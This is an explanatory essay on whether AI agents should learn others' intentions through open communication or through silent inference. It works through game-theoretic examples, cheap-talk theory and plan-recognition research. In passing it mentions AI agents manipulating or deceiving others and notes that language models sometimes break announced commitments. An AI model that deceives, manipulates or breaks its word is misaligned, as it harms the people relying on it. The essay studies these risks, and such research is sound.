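# Open Communication and Silent Inference as Ways of Understanding Other Agents

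## Two ways of learning what another agent wants and intends

An agent, which may be a person, a company or a computer program, can learn what another agent wants, believes or intends by asking it or by watching what it does and inferring the answer. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two people who enjoy each other's company and want to meet. They do better to compare calendars than to guess when the other is free. Comparing takes a minute, and afterwards both friends know what they have told each other. Guessing takes longer, can be wrong, and may happen without the other friend ever knowing.

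Open communication is learning about another agent through questions, answers and declared intentions that both sides know they are exchanging. Silent inference is working out another agent's beliefs, goals or plans from its behaviour or traces, without telling it. The choice between them is now an engineering question, because developers are building software agents that must deal with people and other software, and researchers must decide which social skills to advance first. Understanding others helps an agent cooperate with them, but also deceive or coerce them. If open communication brings most of the benefit with less risk of deception and coercion, it is the safer one to develop.

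### What understanding contributes to cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues set out an agenda for cooperative AI, the study of how artificial intelligence can help people, machines and organisations improve their joint welfare. They take everyone's preferences as given and group the capabilities needed for cooperation into four categories, which traffic illustrates. A self-driving car needs to understand other agents, for example to judge whether a pedestrian holding a phone has noticed it. It needs communication to read a police officer's wave or warn the cars behind of debris. It also needs commitment, the ability to make credible promises and threats. Another driver may leave a gap for a car that has to cross several lanes, but only if that car will keep moving and not stay in the gap. Finally, all road users depend on institutions, the rules and norms that structure behaviour, from which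 side of the road to drive on to the price of entering a congested city.

The friends with their calendars gain understanding by communicating, so the two are not rivals in the list. The article defines understanding as adequately taking into account the consequences of actions, the likely behaviour of others, or the causes of that behaviour, such as beliefs and preferences. How the agent came by this knowledge does not matter, and the definition even covers agents that never reason about others. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, counts because it fits the way others respond to kindness and punishment, even if blind selection produced it. Theory of mind is the narrower ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour.

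A small game that Dafoe and colleagues call a one-sided assurance game shows how much can depend on knowing another's preferences. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose whether to work on problem C or problem D. Each cell of the table gives Row's payoff first.

| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row chooses D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better choosing C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either problem as long as Column works on it too. (C, C) is best for both players and is the game's only equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither would gain by switching alone.

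But Row may not know what Column prefers. If Row thinks that Column will choose C with probability p, then C is worth p − 0.1(1 − p) to Row and D is worth 1 − p, so C is better only when p is above 11/21, or about 0.52. If Row has no idea what Column will do and sets p at 0.5, Row picks D. Column picks C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, when each could have had 1.

Row could find out by asking Column or by reading what Column has published recently, and the payoffs would be the same either way. Column's payoff doubles once Row knows, so Column has an incentive to answer truthfully.

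Knowing what another agent wants is often not enough to predict what it will do. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if they hunt a stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone fares badly, and hunting hares is safe. Even if the hunters know each other's preferences, "both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare" are each stable, so a hunter also needs to know what the other intends. A plain announcement can provide this, because a hunter who says "stag" and is believed then has good reason to hunt stag. In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. Either can announce that he will drive straight on, but the other can pretend not to hear. Chicken is a mixed-motive situation, one in which the parties' interests partly agree (neither driver wants a crash) and partly conflict. The announcements in both games are cheap talk, meaning messages that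 don't directly affect anyone's payoff, bind no one and can't be checked. Cheap talk works well in the Stag Hunt but badly in Chicken.

Talk also requires common ground, even between the best of friends. Common ground is background knowledge that the parties share and presume to be shared. Scuba divers, for example, agree on a small set of hand signs with exact meanings before they dive. Dafoe and colleagues point out that every signal is meaningless without some agreement of this kind.

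### Where the evidence comes from, and who knows about it

Whether a learner asks or infers is a separate question from whether it learns overtly or covertly. The first concerns where the evidence comes from, and the second concerns whether the other party knows what the learner is finding out. A learner can draw on messages or on behaviour, with or without the other's knowledge, which makes four cases.

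| | The other party knows what the learner is finding out | The other party does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from messages | An open question: "Which afternoons are you free?" | A question under a pretext: a salesman chats about holidays to learn what the customer can afford |
| Evidence from behaviour | Agreed observation: a woman lets a household robot watch her lay the table, so that it learns how she likes it | Silent profiling: a bargaining program estimates a rival's deadline from the speed of the rival's replies |

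Open questions and silent profiling differ both in how they gather information and in whether they do so openly. If profiling turned out to do more harm, comparing the two would not show whether reading behaviour or hiding the fact caused the harm, and the remedies differ. If hiding is the cause, agreed observation is acceptable but the salesman's small talk is not, even though he only asks questions.

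Researchers on plan recognition, the task of inferring an agent's goals from its observed actions, have long had terms for part of this distinction. According to *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013), Cohen, Perrault and Allen distinguished keyhole recognition from intended recognition in 1981. In keyhole recognition the recogniser only watches the agent, while in intended recognition the agent acts so that the recogniser will understand. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) also lists obstructed recognition, in which the agent knows it is being watched and deliberately interferes with the recogniser. An agent can therefore know about the observation without welcoming it, and the household robot's case needs both the knowledge and the welcome.

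Most of the technical work is on the keyhole case. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a 2017 survey, the vast majority of plan recognition methods at that time assumed that the observed agent did not know it was being modelled. Research on learning preferences has a similar split. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what an agent values from its behaviour, and Dafoe and colleagues describe the observed agent as oblivious or indifferent to the learner. In assistance games, the observed agent wants the learner to succeed and may become a better teacher with practice, though the learner may still get all its evidence from behaviour, such as demonstrations.

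A single system can also use both kinds of evidence. *Sequential Plan Recognition* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that watches an agent act and lists the hypotheses about its plans that fit what it has done. Because several plans usually fit the same actions, the program then asks the agent whether one candidate plan matches its intentions, revises the list according to the answer, and repeats. To keep the number of questions low, it chooses which plan to ask about by the plan's likelihood or by how much information the answer should yield. On two test domains, it narrowed the list with fewer questions than a baseline method needed. Observation reduces how much the program has to ask, and the answers help it choose between plans that observation alone can't distinguish. However, the first question gives the agent reason to suspect that someone has been watching it.

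### Why the choice matters for research priorities

Differential progress means advancing beneficial or protective capabilities ahead of dangerous ones. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of an online course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the common example of cars and seat belts. The number of road deaths depends partly on whether fast cars or seat belts arrive first. The foundation is a charity that funds research in this field, backed by a $15 million commitment, so its priorities have some practical influence.

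In the Cooperative AI Foundation seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* on 10 March 2022, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that differential progress should be the guiding idea. They argued that skills that make an agent strong in dealings with others can lower social welfare, even when those skills are central to cooperation. For example, understanding others makes it easier to manipulate them, and an agent that can commit to a peace agreement can also commit to a threat. They concluded that the foundation should focus on skills that robustly raise social welfare and hold back from those that are dangerously dual-use, meaning useful for harm as well as cooperation. The foundation has since written the idea into its mission. It reserves the term "cooperative capabilities" for those that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments, and it gives the ability to understand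 other agents as an example of a capability that can help or harm.

Understanding other agents may therefore be dangerous, but perhaps some ways of gaining that understanding are less dangerous than others. *Back-fire Risks* concedes that it is not yet clear what differential development, the seat-belt idea, would look like in cooperative AI, and recommends case-by-case caution about what to study and publish. *Cooperative AI*, a personal post for beginners by a member of the foundation's staff, grants that these capabilities are potentially dangerous but argues that they are advancing outside the field anyway, so the field should study and steer them. If that is right, agents will become capable of silent inference even if the field neglects it. Work on open communication could still matter by giving them a good alternative.

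Funders have begun to pay for the measurements that such decisions require. A Cooperative AI Foundation grant for 2025–2026 supports Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University in measuring coercive capabilities in AI systems, some of which are also needed for cooperation. In 2026 the foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA in the *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which supports research on large populations of agents with different owners. Such agents will often have mixed motives, and the choice between open communication and silent inference matters most when they do.

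The foundation also distinguishes a capability, what a system can do, from a propensity, what it tends to do. In the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli gives deception as a clear example, since an agent may be able to deceive without being inclined to. The advice "build the open route" could refer to a capability, which would mean training agents to be good at asking and answering, or to a propensity, which would mean training agents to ask first even when they are fully able to profile others. Tilli warns against relying too heavily on propensities seen today, since developers have tuned current models to be helpful and harmless and may train later agents for other purposes.

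An agent can also be too open. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism because few people would deploy an agent that always cooperates and that anyone can exploit. An agent that truthfully answered every question would have the same weakness.

### A test for cooperation bias

Dafoe and colleagues leave open whether anyone can identify capabilities that are disproportionately useful for cooperation rather than coercion. A capability is cooperation-biased if it is more useful for mutual gain than for gain at another's expense. One way to test for this is to give the capability to a single agent, hold everything else fixed, and measure the change in the joint payoff and the partner's payoff, both in games where the agents' interests agree and in games where they conflict. A cooperation-biased capability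 should raise the joint payoff when interests agree and should not lower the partner's payoff when they conflict.

Excellent silent inference would let an agent foresee the other player's move. The table shows this ability in the assurance game, Chicken, and matching pennies. Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict in which each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins a point from the other if the sides match or loses a point if they differ. The agent with the ability is listed first in each pair.

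| Game | Nobody has the skill | One agent has it, partner unaware | One agent has it, partner aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance (Row at even odds) | 0, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Matching pennies | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

Foresight helps the players cooperate in the assurance game, which benefits the partner. In matching pennies, the joint payoff stays at zero and the partner loses a point every round. Foresight therefore fails the test and counts as dual-use, because it can help or harm the partner depending on the game.

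The game of Chicken gives an odder result. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, a driver gets 1.5 for going straight while the other swerves, 0.5 for swerving while the other goes straight, 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If neither driver can predict the other, each may choose as if by tossing a fair coin, which is an equilibrium of the game. They then average 0.75 each and crash a quarter of the time. If one driver can secretly predict the other's choice, they never crash and both averages rise to 1. But if the other driver learns of this skill, he goes straight every time, sure that the first will swerve. He then gets 1.5 and the driver with the skill gets 0.5, less than the 0.75 he would average without it. The joint payoff is 2 whether or not the skill is secret, so disclosure only shifts payoff from the driver who predicts to the one who is predicted.

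Game theorists know that seeing another agent's move can hurt the agent who sees it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) notes that this happens to the second mover in games where moving first is an advantage. It also proves that almost any game can have a negative marginal value of information unless one restricts in advance how the game may change. An agent known to read others well can also lose partners, which can hurt both sides. In an example from *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), one player can see the other's move, so the other avoids exploitation by choosing a safe option that leaves both with nothing. Both did better when neither could see the other's move.

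Dafoe and colleagues think it plausible that skill in open communication would pass the test when the communication is cheap talk, since an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. The result also depends on which games are compared. They count 144 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes. The overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest, so a test that weighted them all equally would make most skills look good, but agents may not encounter games in those proportions.

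The effects on outsiders also matter. Two sellers who learn to read each other's pricing may raise their joint payoff at their customers' expense, which would count as a success if only the sellers' payoffs were compared. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduces a variant of the board game Diplomacy for testing language models, has a criterion that guards against this: a good test environment should reward skills that promote cooperation among all players more than other skills, and leave little use for betrayal or pacts against third parties. The number of agents that gain the skill matters as well. Dafoe and colleagues argue that coercive skills tend to cancel out when everyone acquires them, as chess training does when both players receive it, while cooperative skills add up. A skill that looks harmful when one agent has it may look less harmful once it is common, though this is less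 reassuring when the skill destroys value instead of just moving it between agents.

Games on paper also differ greatly from deployed systems. Tilli doubts that language models' behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games reveals much about real settings. Her reasons are that the games are too simple, that small changes in wording sway the models, and that the games probably appear in the training data. She proposes studying one property at a time, such as theory of mind or deception, to see how it affects outcomes across many tasks. The payoff test fits that programme, provided that its games are a starting point.

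People who would apply such a test to asking and inferring can still disagree about what it will find, and about whether it compares the right things. Most of the authors who supply the arguments were writing about something narrower than the choice between the two routes, but their arguments support four positions:

- Researchers should advance open communication first, because a party that knows what it is giving away can refuse to give it.
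- Open communication cannot come first, because nobody can frame a useful question or interpret the answer without silently inferring what the other believes and means.
- Open communication is no safer, because questions, answers and declared intentions serve a manipulator as well as they serve a friend.
- The contrast between the routes is the wrong one, and any method of learning about others should stand or fall by whether they consented to it and whether someone can verify what they say.

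## The case for favouring open communication

Open communication requires two willing parties, whereas one party can carry out silent inference alone. A buyer who asks a seller for her lowest price may get no answer, and she may ignore what he tells her about his budget. If he infers her lowest price from her past sales, he doesn't need her cooperation. Much of the case for researchers advancing open communication first can rest on this difference. The case is also stronger because talk carries less information as the parties' interests diverge, and because a message, unlike a private guess, can let each party know what the other knows. These claims come from separate literatures, and most of that work doesn't compare the two routes.

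### Refusing to speak and refusing to listen

Dafoe and colleagues argue in only half a sentence that listeners can ignore cheap talk. They cite one experiment, from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018).

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the agents were small neural networks that learned everything from scratch. Groups of five agents played two video games in which an agent earned a point for each apple it picked. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain nearby, so greedy picking leaves the orchard bare. In both games, each agent gains in the short run by letting others do the cleaning or limit their picking, but all of them do better if they all cooperate.

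Jaques and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for influencing each other's next actions. For messages, they calculated this reward from two predictions of what the listener will do, one based on the message the speaker sent and the other averaged over the messages it might have sent. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose a listener cleans the river half the time on average, but nine times in ten after seeing a certain symbol. The speaker then earns 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, for sending that symbol, and would earn zero for one that didn't change how likely the listener was to clean.

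In a first experiment, agents earned this reward through their ordinary actions. The groups collected more apples, but Jaques and colleagues conceded that one agent might influence another in a non-cooperative way. For example, the games let agents fine each other 50 points, and a fine could change the victim's behaviour without benefiting the victim.

The second experiment applied the influence reward to messages. At every step each agent sent one symbol from a small set, and the others received it a step later. The part of the network that chose messages earned the influence reward, while the part that chose actions learned only from the game's points. Jaques and colleagues argue that this arrangement removes the worry about harmful influence. Listeners can ignore messages, and a listener that seeks only its own points will change its actions only if a message helps it earn more, so influential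 messages should be useful to the listener.

Agents with this reward learned faster than agents with only the channel, and they earned more as a group for most of the training. Their symbols also matched their own actions more consistently. Listeners responded selectively, and a speaker's influence rose above its own average in fewer than one in ten steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn more individually, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

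These correlations fit the idea that listeners act only on messages that help them, though they may partly reflect runs in which the agents learned better overall. Jaques and colleagues also caution that lying might benefit the liar in a single encounter. Their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence over time.

In a third experiment, the agents had no message channel. Each agent watched the others, learned to predict their actions, and rewarded itself for its estimated influence. The final collective rewards allow a rough comparison of communication and silent inference.

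| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents, no influence reward | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by silently predicting others | 392 | 588 |

Silent prediction did much better in Cleanup and messages did much better in Harvest, so neither was consistently better for cooperation. The claim that listeners are safe because they can ignore messages rests mostly on reasoning, since nobody gave the skill to one agent alone and measured what its partners lost.

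The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, a lecture on the theory of cheap talk, notes that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and everybody ignores them. The parties can therefore always behave as if the channel did not exist. But the option to ignore messages protects only listeners who know when to use it, and some may not be able to ignore a message at all, such as a language model that has to read everything in its prompt.

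Neither Dafoe and colleagues nor Jaques and colleagues discuss the speaker's freedom to stay silent, which matters more for the comparison with inference. Someone can refuse to answer a question without changing anything else she does, but to avoid being read she has to change her behaviour. A commuter who wants nobody to learn where she works can decline to say, but to keep an observer from finding out she would have to vary her route or stop going to work. Disguising behaviour is easy in some games, but it would usually interfere with the behaviour's purpose.

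Refusing to answer can still reveal the answer, though. If a landlord asks every applicant about pets, and those without pets gladly answer, a refusal suggests that the applicant has one. She can avoid this by falsely saying no if the landlord can't check. Refusing becomes harder when he can, which is a problem for schemes that rely on verified disclosure.

### How much talk reveals when interests differ

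The freedom to refuse matters more because talk and inference can reveal different things, as they do in matching pennies. The player who wins when the coins match wants to know which side the other will show, and the other has every reason not to tell. Dafoe and colleagues make the general point that, under pure conflict, if one agent wants a message heard, the other doesn't want to hear it. An announcement of "heads" is therefore worthless to the listener, who loses nothing by ignoring it.

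Now suppose that the second player habitually shows heads 60% of the time. The first player can notice this by watching in silence. A fair coin would give about 50 heads in 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 5, so 60 heads in the first 100 would already look suspicious. If he then always shows heads, he wins a point in 60% of rounds and loses one in 40%, gaining an average of 0.2 points a round at her expense. She can protect herself by tossing the coin instead of choosing, but only if she realises that she has a habit and that somebody is exploiting it.

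Most dealings fall between pure conflict, as in matching pennies, and perfect agreement. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows a fact and sends a message to a receiver, who must act on it. The message affects their payoffs only through the receiver's action. They proved that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and, in effect, reports only which range contains the truth. The theorem holds, though Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a corrected one.

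For example, a financial adviser knows what share θ of a client's savings belongs in a certain fund, while the client thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The client wants to invest exactly θ, but the adviser earns commission and wants him to invest θ + b, where b is her bias. Each loses the square of the difference between the share he invests and the share they want him to invest. Here b = 1/20, so she wants him to invest five percentage points too much.

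She can't communicate by giving exact figures, because if he believed them, she would add five points to each, and if he learned to subtract five, she would add ten. She has less reason to exaggerate if she reports only a range, because overstating θ then means naming a higher range, and he may invest more than even she wants.

Each border between two ranges must fall where she is indifferent between the two reports, or she would misreport values of θ near it. He responds to a report by investing the midpoint of the range, so if the lower range has length L and the upper has length M, he invests either L/2 below the border or M/2 above it. When θ is on the border, her target is b above it, and she is indifferent if that target is halfway between his two possible investments, which requires (M − L)/4 = b. Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it.

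With b = 1/20, each range is 1/5 longer than the one before. Three ranges with lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15 exactly fill the space between 0 and 1, with cuts at 2/15 and 7/15. Four ranges can't fit, because even if the first had no length, the other three would need 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5, which is more than 1. She can therefore tell him "low", "middle" or "high", and he will invest 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15.

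θ falls in a range of length L with probability L, and his average squared error there is L²/12. Adding L³/12 over the three ranges gives an expected loss of about 0.016. With no message, he would invest half his savings and lose 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. Hearing one of three words from a biased adviser therefore removes about four-fifths of his expected loss. The same calculation works for other biases, using the largest number of ranges that each bias allows.

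| Adviser's bias b | Ranges she can report | Client's expected loss | Adviser's expected loss | Adviser's loss if the client simply knew θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.101 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.063 |

At a bias of 1/4, a second range would have to be longer than the first by the whole distance from 0 to 1. No second range can fit, so at this bias or any larger one, her messages tell him nothing. Crawford and Sobel show under fairly general assumptions that the receiver's expected payoff rises as the two parties' preferences become more similar, if they settle on the equilibrium with the most ranges. Jaques and colleagues, reviewing early experiments with learning agents, similarly report that self-interested agents did not learn to use cheap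 talk effectively.

Cheap talk is attractive to someone worried about dual-use capabilities because listeners discount what a speaker says in proportion to her motive for misleading them, however skilful she is. Silent inference has no comparable limit, since an enemy can read the 60/40 habit as easily as anyone else can.

The table also raises a difficulty for this argument. At every level of bias, the adviser would do better on average if the client knew θ. She would still lose b² each time, because he would invest less than she wants, but she would avoid the losses from his errors, which reduce her payoff as much as his. With b = 1/20, her expected loss would fall from about 0.018 to 0.0025. If the client could work out θ silently from, say, her dealings with other clients, both would benefit on average.

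So silent inference doesn't always harm the agent being read, and the loss of information in talk doesn't always protect that agent. In matching pennies, this loss protects the player whom the other would exploit. In the advice game it hurts both players, and at a bias of 1/4 it prevents an exchange from which both could have gained a good deal. However, the adviser gains from being read only on average. With b = 1/20, she prefers the vague report when θ is less than a tenth below the amount it would lead him to invest, because he then invests more than he should. This happens in about 27% of cases. An adviser who knows she is in one of them would not want to be read, even if she would have agreed to it before learning θ.

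The client's own research can also make the adviser's messages less informative. Moreno de Barreda (2010) showed this in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* by extending the model to a decision maker who has some imperfect evidence of his own. An adviser who expects her client to give her words less weight has more reason to exaggerate. Silent inference that is only partly accurate may therefore displace some of the communication it supplements, which is a reason to develop communication first.

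Talk can achieve more than a single vague message does. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, proved that a small chance of messages going astray can raise both parties' welfare at almost every level of bias in the standard version of the model. They trace the idea to an example by Roger Myerson in which one player has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and sends it in just one of two possible situations. If the pigeon arrives, the other player knows which situation they are in. If it doesn't, he can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this doubt makes it worthwhile for the sender to use the pigeon honestly. Blume and colleagues also describe Krishna and Morgan's finding that a two-way conversation followed by a further message can almost always leave both parties better off than the best single message.

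Speakers who can commit in advance often do better still. *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (2026), a recent engineering paper, contrasts cheap talk with settings where the sender commits to a disclosure policy beforehand, which often allows richer communication. The adviser would like to commit to honesty before she learns θ, but she can't.

All these results assume that listeners are suitably sceptical. Crawford notes that when interests are directly opposed, messages should have no effect in equilibrium, but they can still sway people who reason only a step or two ahead. These people start from a message's literal meaning and adjust for the speaker's motives, sometimes by too little. The drop in information as interests diverge therefore protects careful listeners much more than trusting ones.

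### What a message lets both parties know

The limits on talk matter less when agents' interests agree, and in those cases a message can do something that even perfect silent inference cannot. Dafoe and colleagues' Stag Hunt has these payoffs, with Row's listed first.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| Row hunts hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

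A hunter who thinks her partner will hunt stag with probability p expects a payoff of p − 1.2(1 − p) from hunting stag and 0 from hunting hare. Stag is the better choice only when p is above 6/11, or about 0.55. At even odds, she expects to lose 0.1 by hunting stag, so she hunts hare.

Suppose Ana can read Ben's mind without his knowing it. She sees that he puts the chance of her hunting stag at 50%. That is below his threshold, so she correctly predicts that he will hunt hare. She hunts hare too, and they both get 0. If she instead says "stag" and this raises his estimate to 60%, he expects 0.12 from hunting stag, so he hunts stag. She then has good reason to join him, and they both get 1.

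An agent can silently infer how confident its partner is, but this can't make the partner more confident, because the partner doesn't know that anything has changed. A message can raise the partner's confidence and let the speaker know that it has done so. If it is heard face to face, it can also create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ben knows that Ana said "stag", Ana knows that he heard it, and he knows that she knows. Dafoe and colleagues mention that money and revolutions depend on beliefs of this kind. A citizen who privately infers that most of her neighbours hate the government may still stay at home unless she expects them to protest too.

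People can also make something public without words. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people treat eye contact as a sign of common knowledge, and a hunter who picks up her spear in plain view makes her intention public too. In one of Jaques and colleagues' games, an agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so others could infer from its movement that there was an apple they could not see. The advantage of open communication extends to anything both parties can see each other noticing, which can include an agreed observation but excludes a question asked under a pretext.

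### Why anyone should believe "stag"

A public announcement helps only if the listener believes it. Crawford distinguishes two properties that might make it believable. A message about the speaker's intentions is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to do as she said once the listener believes her. It is self-signalling if she wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true.

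"Stag" is self-committing, but Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that this isn't enough. Crawford illustrates the objection with a version of the game in which two stag hunters get 9 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter gets 8 if the other hunts stag but only 7 if both hunt hare. A hunter needs to be at least 7/8 sure that her partner will hunt stag before it is worth doing so herself. Even if she has decided on hare, she prefers her partner to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. So she will say "stag" whatever she means to do. The message is therefore not self-signalling, and Aumann concluded that it conveys no information.

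The objection has much less force against Dafoe and colleagues' payoffs. In their game, a hare hunter gets 0 whatever her partner does, so she gains nothing by persuading him to hunt stag. Whether an announcement of "stag" is believable depends on whether a player who hunts hare benefits when the other hunts stag.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin disagreed with Aumann even about his own version. One reply is that Aumann assumes the speaker has already chosen her action. If she hasn't, and expects her partner to believe her, stag becomes the better plan for her too, since it would give her 9 instead of 8. Theory alone doesn't settle the matter, because according to Crawford, two equilibria remain when one hunter can speak, even after ruling out implausible cases. In one she says "stag" and hunts stag, and in the other she says "hare" and hunts hare.

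Experiments give qualified support for communication. Crawford reports that most people playing a game like this for the first time hunt hare if they can't communicate. When they can exchange messages, their behaviour is fairly consistent with the theory, though the theory allows both outcomes. Messages from both sides may work better than messages from one, and extra rounds of talk don't seem to help. Speakers can still break their word, as language models sometimes do.

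Talk has a clearer advantage when two people have to choose between equally sensible plans. In the Battle of the Sexes game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a boxing match and the other the ballet. Each gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite place, 1 for meeting at the other's, and 0 for missing each other. If they can't speak and nothing distinguishes their roles, in equilibrium each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet only four times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of 2/3.

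When two people want to meet but prefer different places, thinking harder about each other may not help. If each expects the other to go to their own favourite place, each will go to the other's favourite and they will miss each other. Crawford shows that couples do somewhat better when people differ in how many steps ahead they think, because those who think further ahead accommodate those who don't. In a population divided equally between the two kinds, couples meet half the time. An announcement by one partner solves the problem, giving the speaker a payoff of 2 and the listener a payoff of 1. Crawford reports that in experiments with such games, one-way messages work better than two-way ones, presumably because two people can announce different places.

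### How much certainty is enough

If common knowledge requires an endless series of "I know that you know", an unreliable channel can never establish it. Ariel Rubinstein showed how serious this problem can be in 1989 with his electronic mail game. The same problem applies to the two hunters.

Suppose that on half of all days there is no stag in the forest, and anyone who hunts one on those days loses 1.2. On the other days, the payoffs in the table above apply. Only Ana can see which kind of day it is. When there is a stag, her computer automatically sends Ben's computer a message. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a one in a hundred chance of getting lost. Each hunter sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

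If Ben receives nothing, there is almost certainly no stag, so he hunts hare. Suppose Ana has seen a stag but gets no confirmation from Ben. Either her message was lost, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and his confirmation was lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. The first is slightly more likely, so from her point of view the chance that Ben got her message is just under one half. This is below the 6/11 she needs to hunt stag, so she hunts hare.

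Ben can reason in the same way when he has replied and heard nothing more. His reply is slightly more likely to have been lost than Ana's next confirmation, and if it was lost, she is hunting hare, so he does too. The argument repeats at every stage. After twenty confirmations, both hunters know that there is a stag, know that the other knows, and so on for many more layers, but two perfectly rational hunters would still go after hare. Making the channel more reliable doesn't help as long as it can still fail.

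Rubinstein thought the result paradoxical, since hardly anyone would expect real people to behave like this. The result also depends on how confident a player must be to hunt stag. If a lone stag hunter lost less than 1 instead of 1.2, that threshold would fall below one half, and with a sufficiently reliable channel the argument would fail at the first confirmation. The confirmations are also part of the problem, and an agent designed to wait for complete certainty can do worse than one that sends one message and acts. If Ana's computer could send only one message and Ben could not reply, he could hunt stag whenever it arrived. Ana would then be 99% sure that he would hunt stag, and could expect a payoff of about 0.98 from doing the same.

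People seem to manage with less than full common knowledge. Dafoe and colleagues consider the definition with infinitely many levels too strict for humans and mention several looser ones, such as requiring more than 90% confidence at each level or stopping after two or three levels. The electronic mail game is therefore more a warning to designers of machine protocols than a reason to doubt the value of talk.

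Common knowledge can also be harmful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If two players repeat the game ten times, and both know that the tenth round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round. Then neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this reasoning needs about as many layers of mutual knowledge as there are rounds. With fewer layers, some cooperation can survive. A public announcement of the final round could supply the missing layers and make both players worse off if they had been cooperating.

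### Correcting a mistaken belief

Openness also gives the other party a chance to correct mistakes. Suppose a recruiter sees a two-year gap in a candidate's career and wrongly infers that she was ill. If he rejects her without mentioning this, she never learns the reason and can't correct him. Later experience won't correct him either, because he never sees how she would have done in the job. If he asks, she can tell him that she was looking after a child. Mirsky and colleagues' plan-recognition program uses a simple version of this safeguard when it shows an agent one of its hypotheses and asks whether it is right.

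A person's corrections to a program's beliefs about her are only as reliable as her knowledge of herself. Dafoe and colleagues note that people may lack adequate conscious access to their own preferences and probably can't express their preferences on broad matters completely. A program that has tracked someone's purchases for a year may predict her next one better than she can, and she may sincerely tell it that a correct belief is wrong.

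Corrections also have the same limits as any other unverified claim. A candidate who really had been ill would have a reason to deny it, so the recruiter has to discount the denial. But the candidate now knows what he suspects and can offer evidence against it, such as a reference from someone who knew her at the time. She would not have known to do so if he had kept his suspicion to himself.

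## The case that communication depends on silent inference

Suppose the recruiter asks about the gap in the candidate's career and she says, "I had family commitments." Her answer is better evidence than the gap was, but he still has to infer whether she means a baby, a sick parent or something she would rather not discuss, and decide whether to believe her. If interpreting her answer takes the same skill as drawing conclusions from her behaviour, researchers can't develop open communication without also developing silent inference. Philosophers and linguists supply most of the premises for this argument, although they were trying to explain how people understand each other and had no view on which skills machines should get first.

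### What a hearer has to work out

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, separated two senses of the verb "mean". If spots on a patient's skin mean measles, the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even when it isn't, because the conductor may have made a mistake. The spots are only a symptom, whereas the conductor meant something by the rings. Grice called this second kind of meaning non-natural and tried to define it.

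Trying to make someone believe something isn't enough to communicate it. A man who leaves a rival's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to suspect the rival, but he isn't telling the detective anything. Wanting the other person to notice the intention isn't enough either. A child who feels faint may let his mother see how pale he is, hoping that she will help. She may realise what he wants, but his pallor would worry her even if she didn't.

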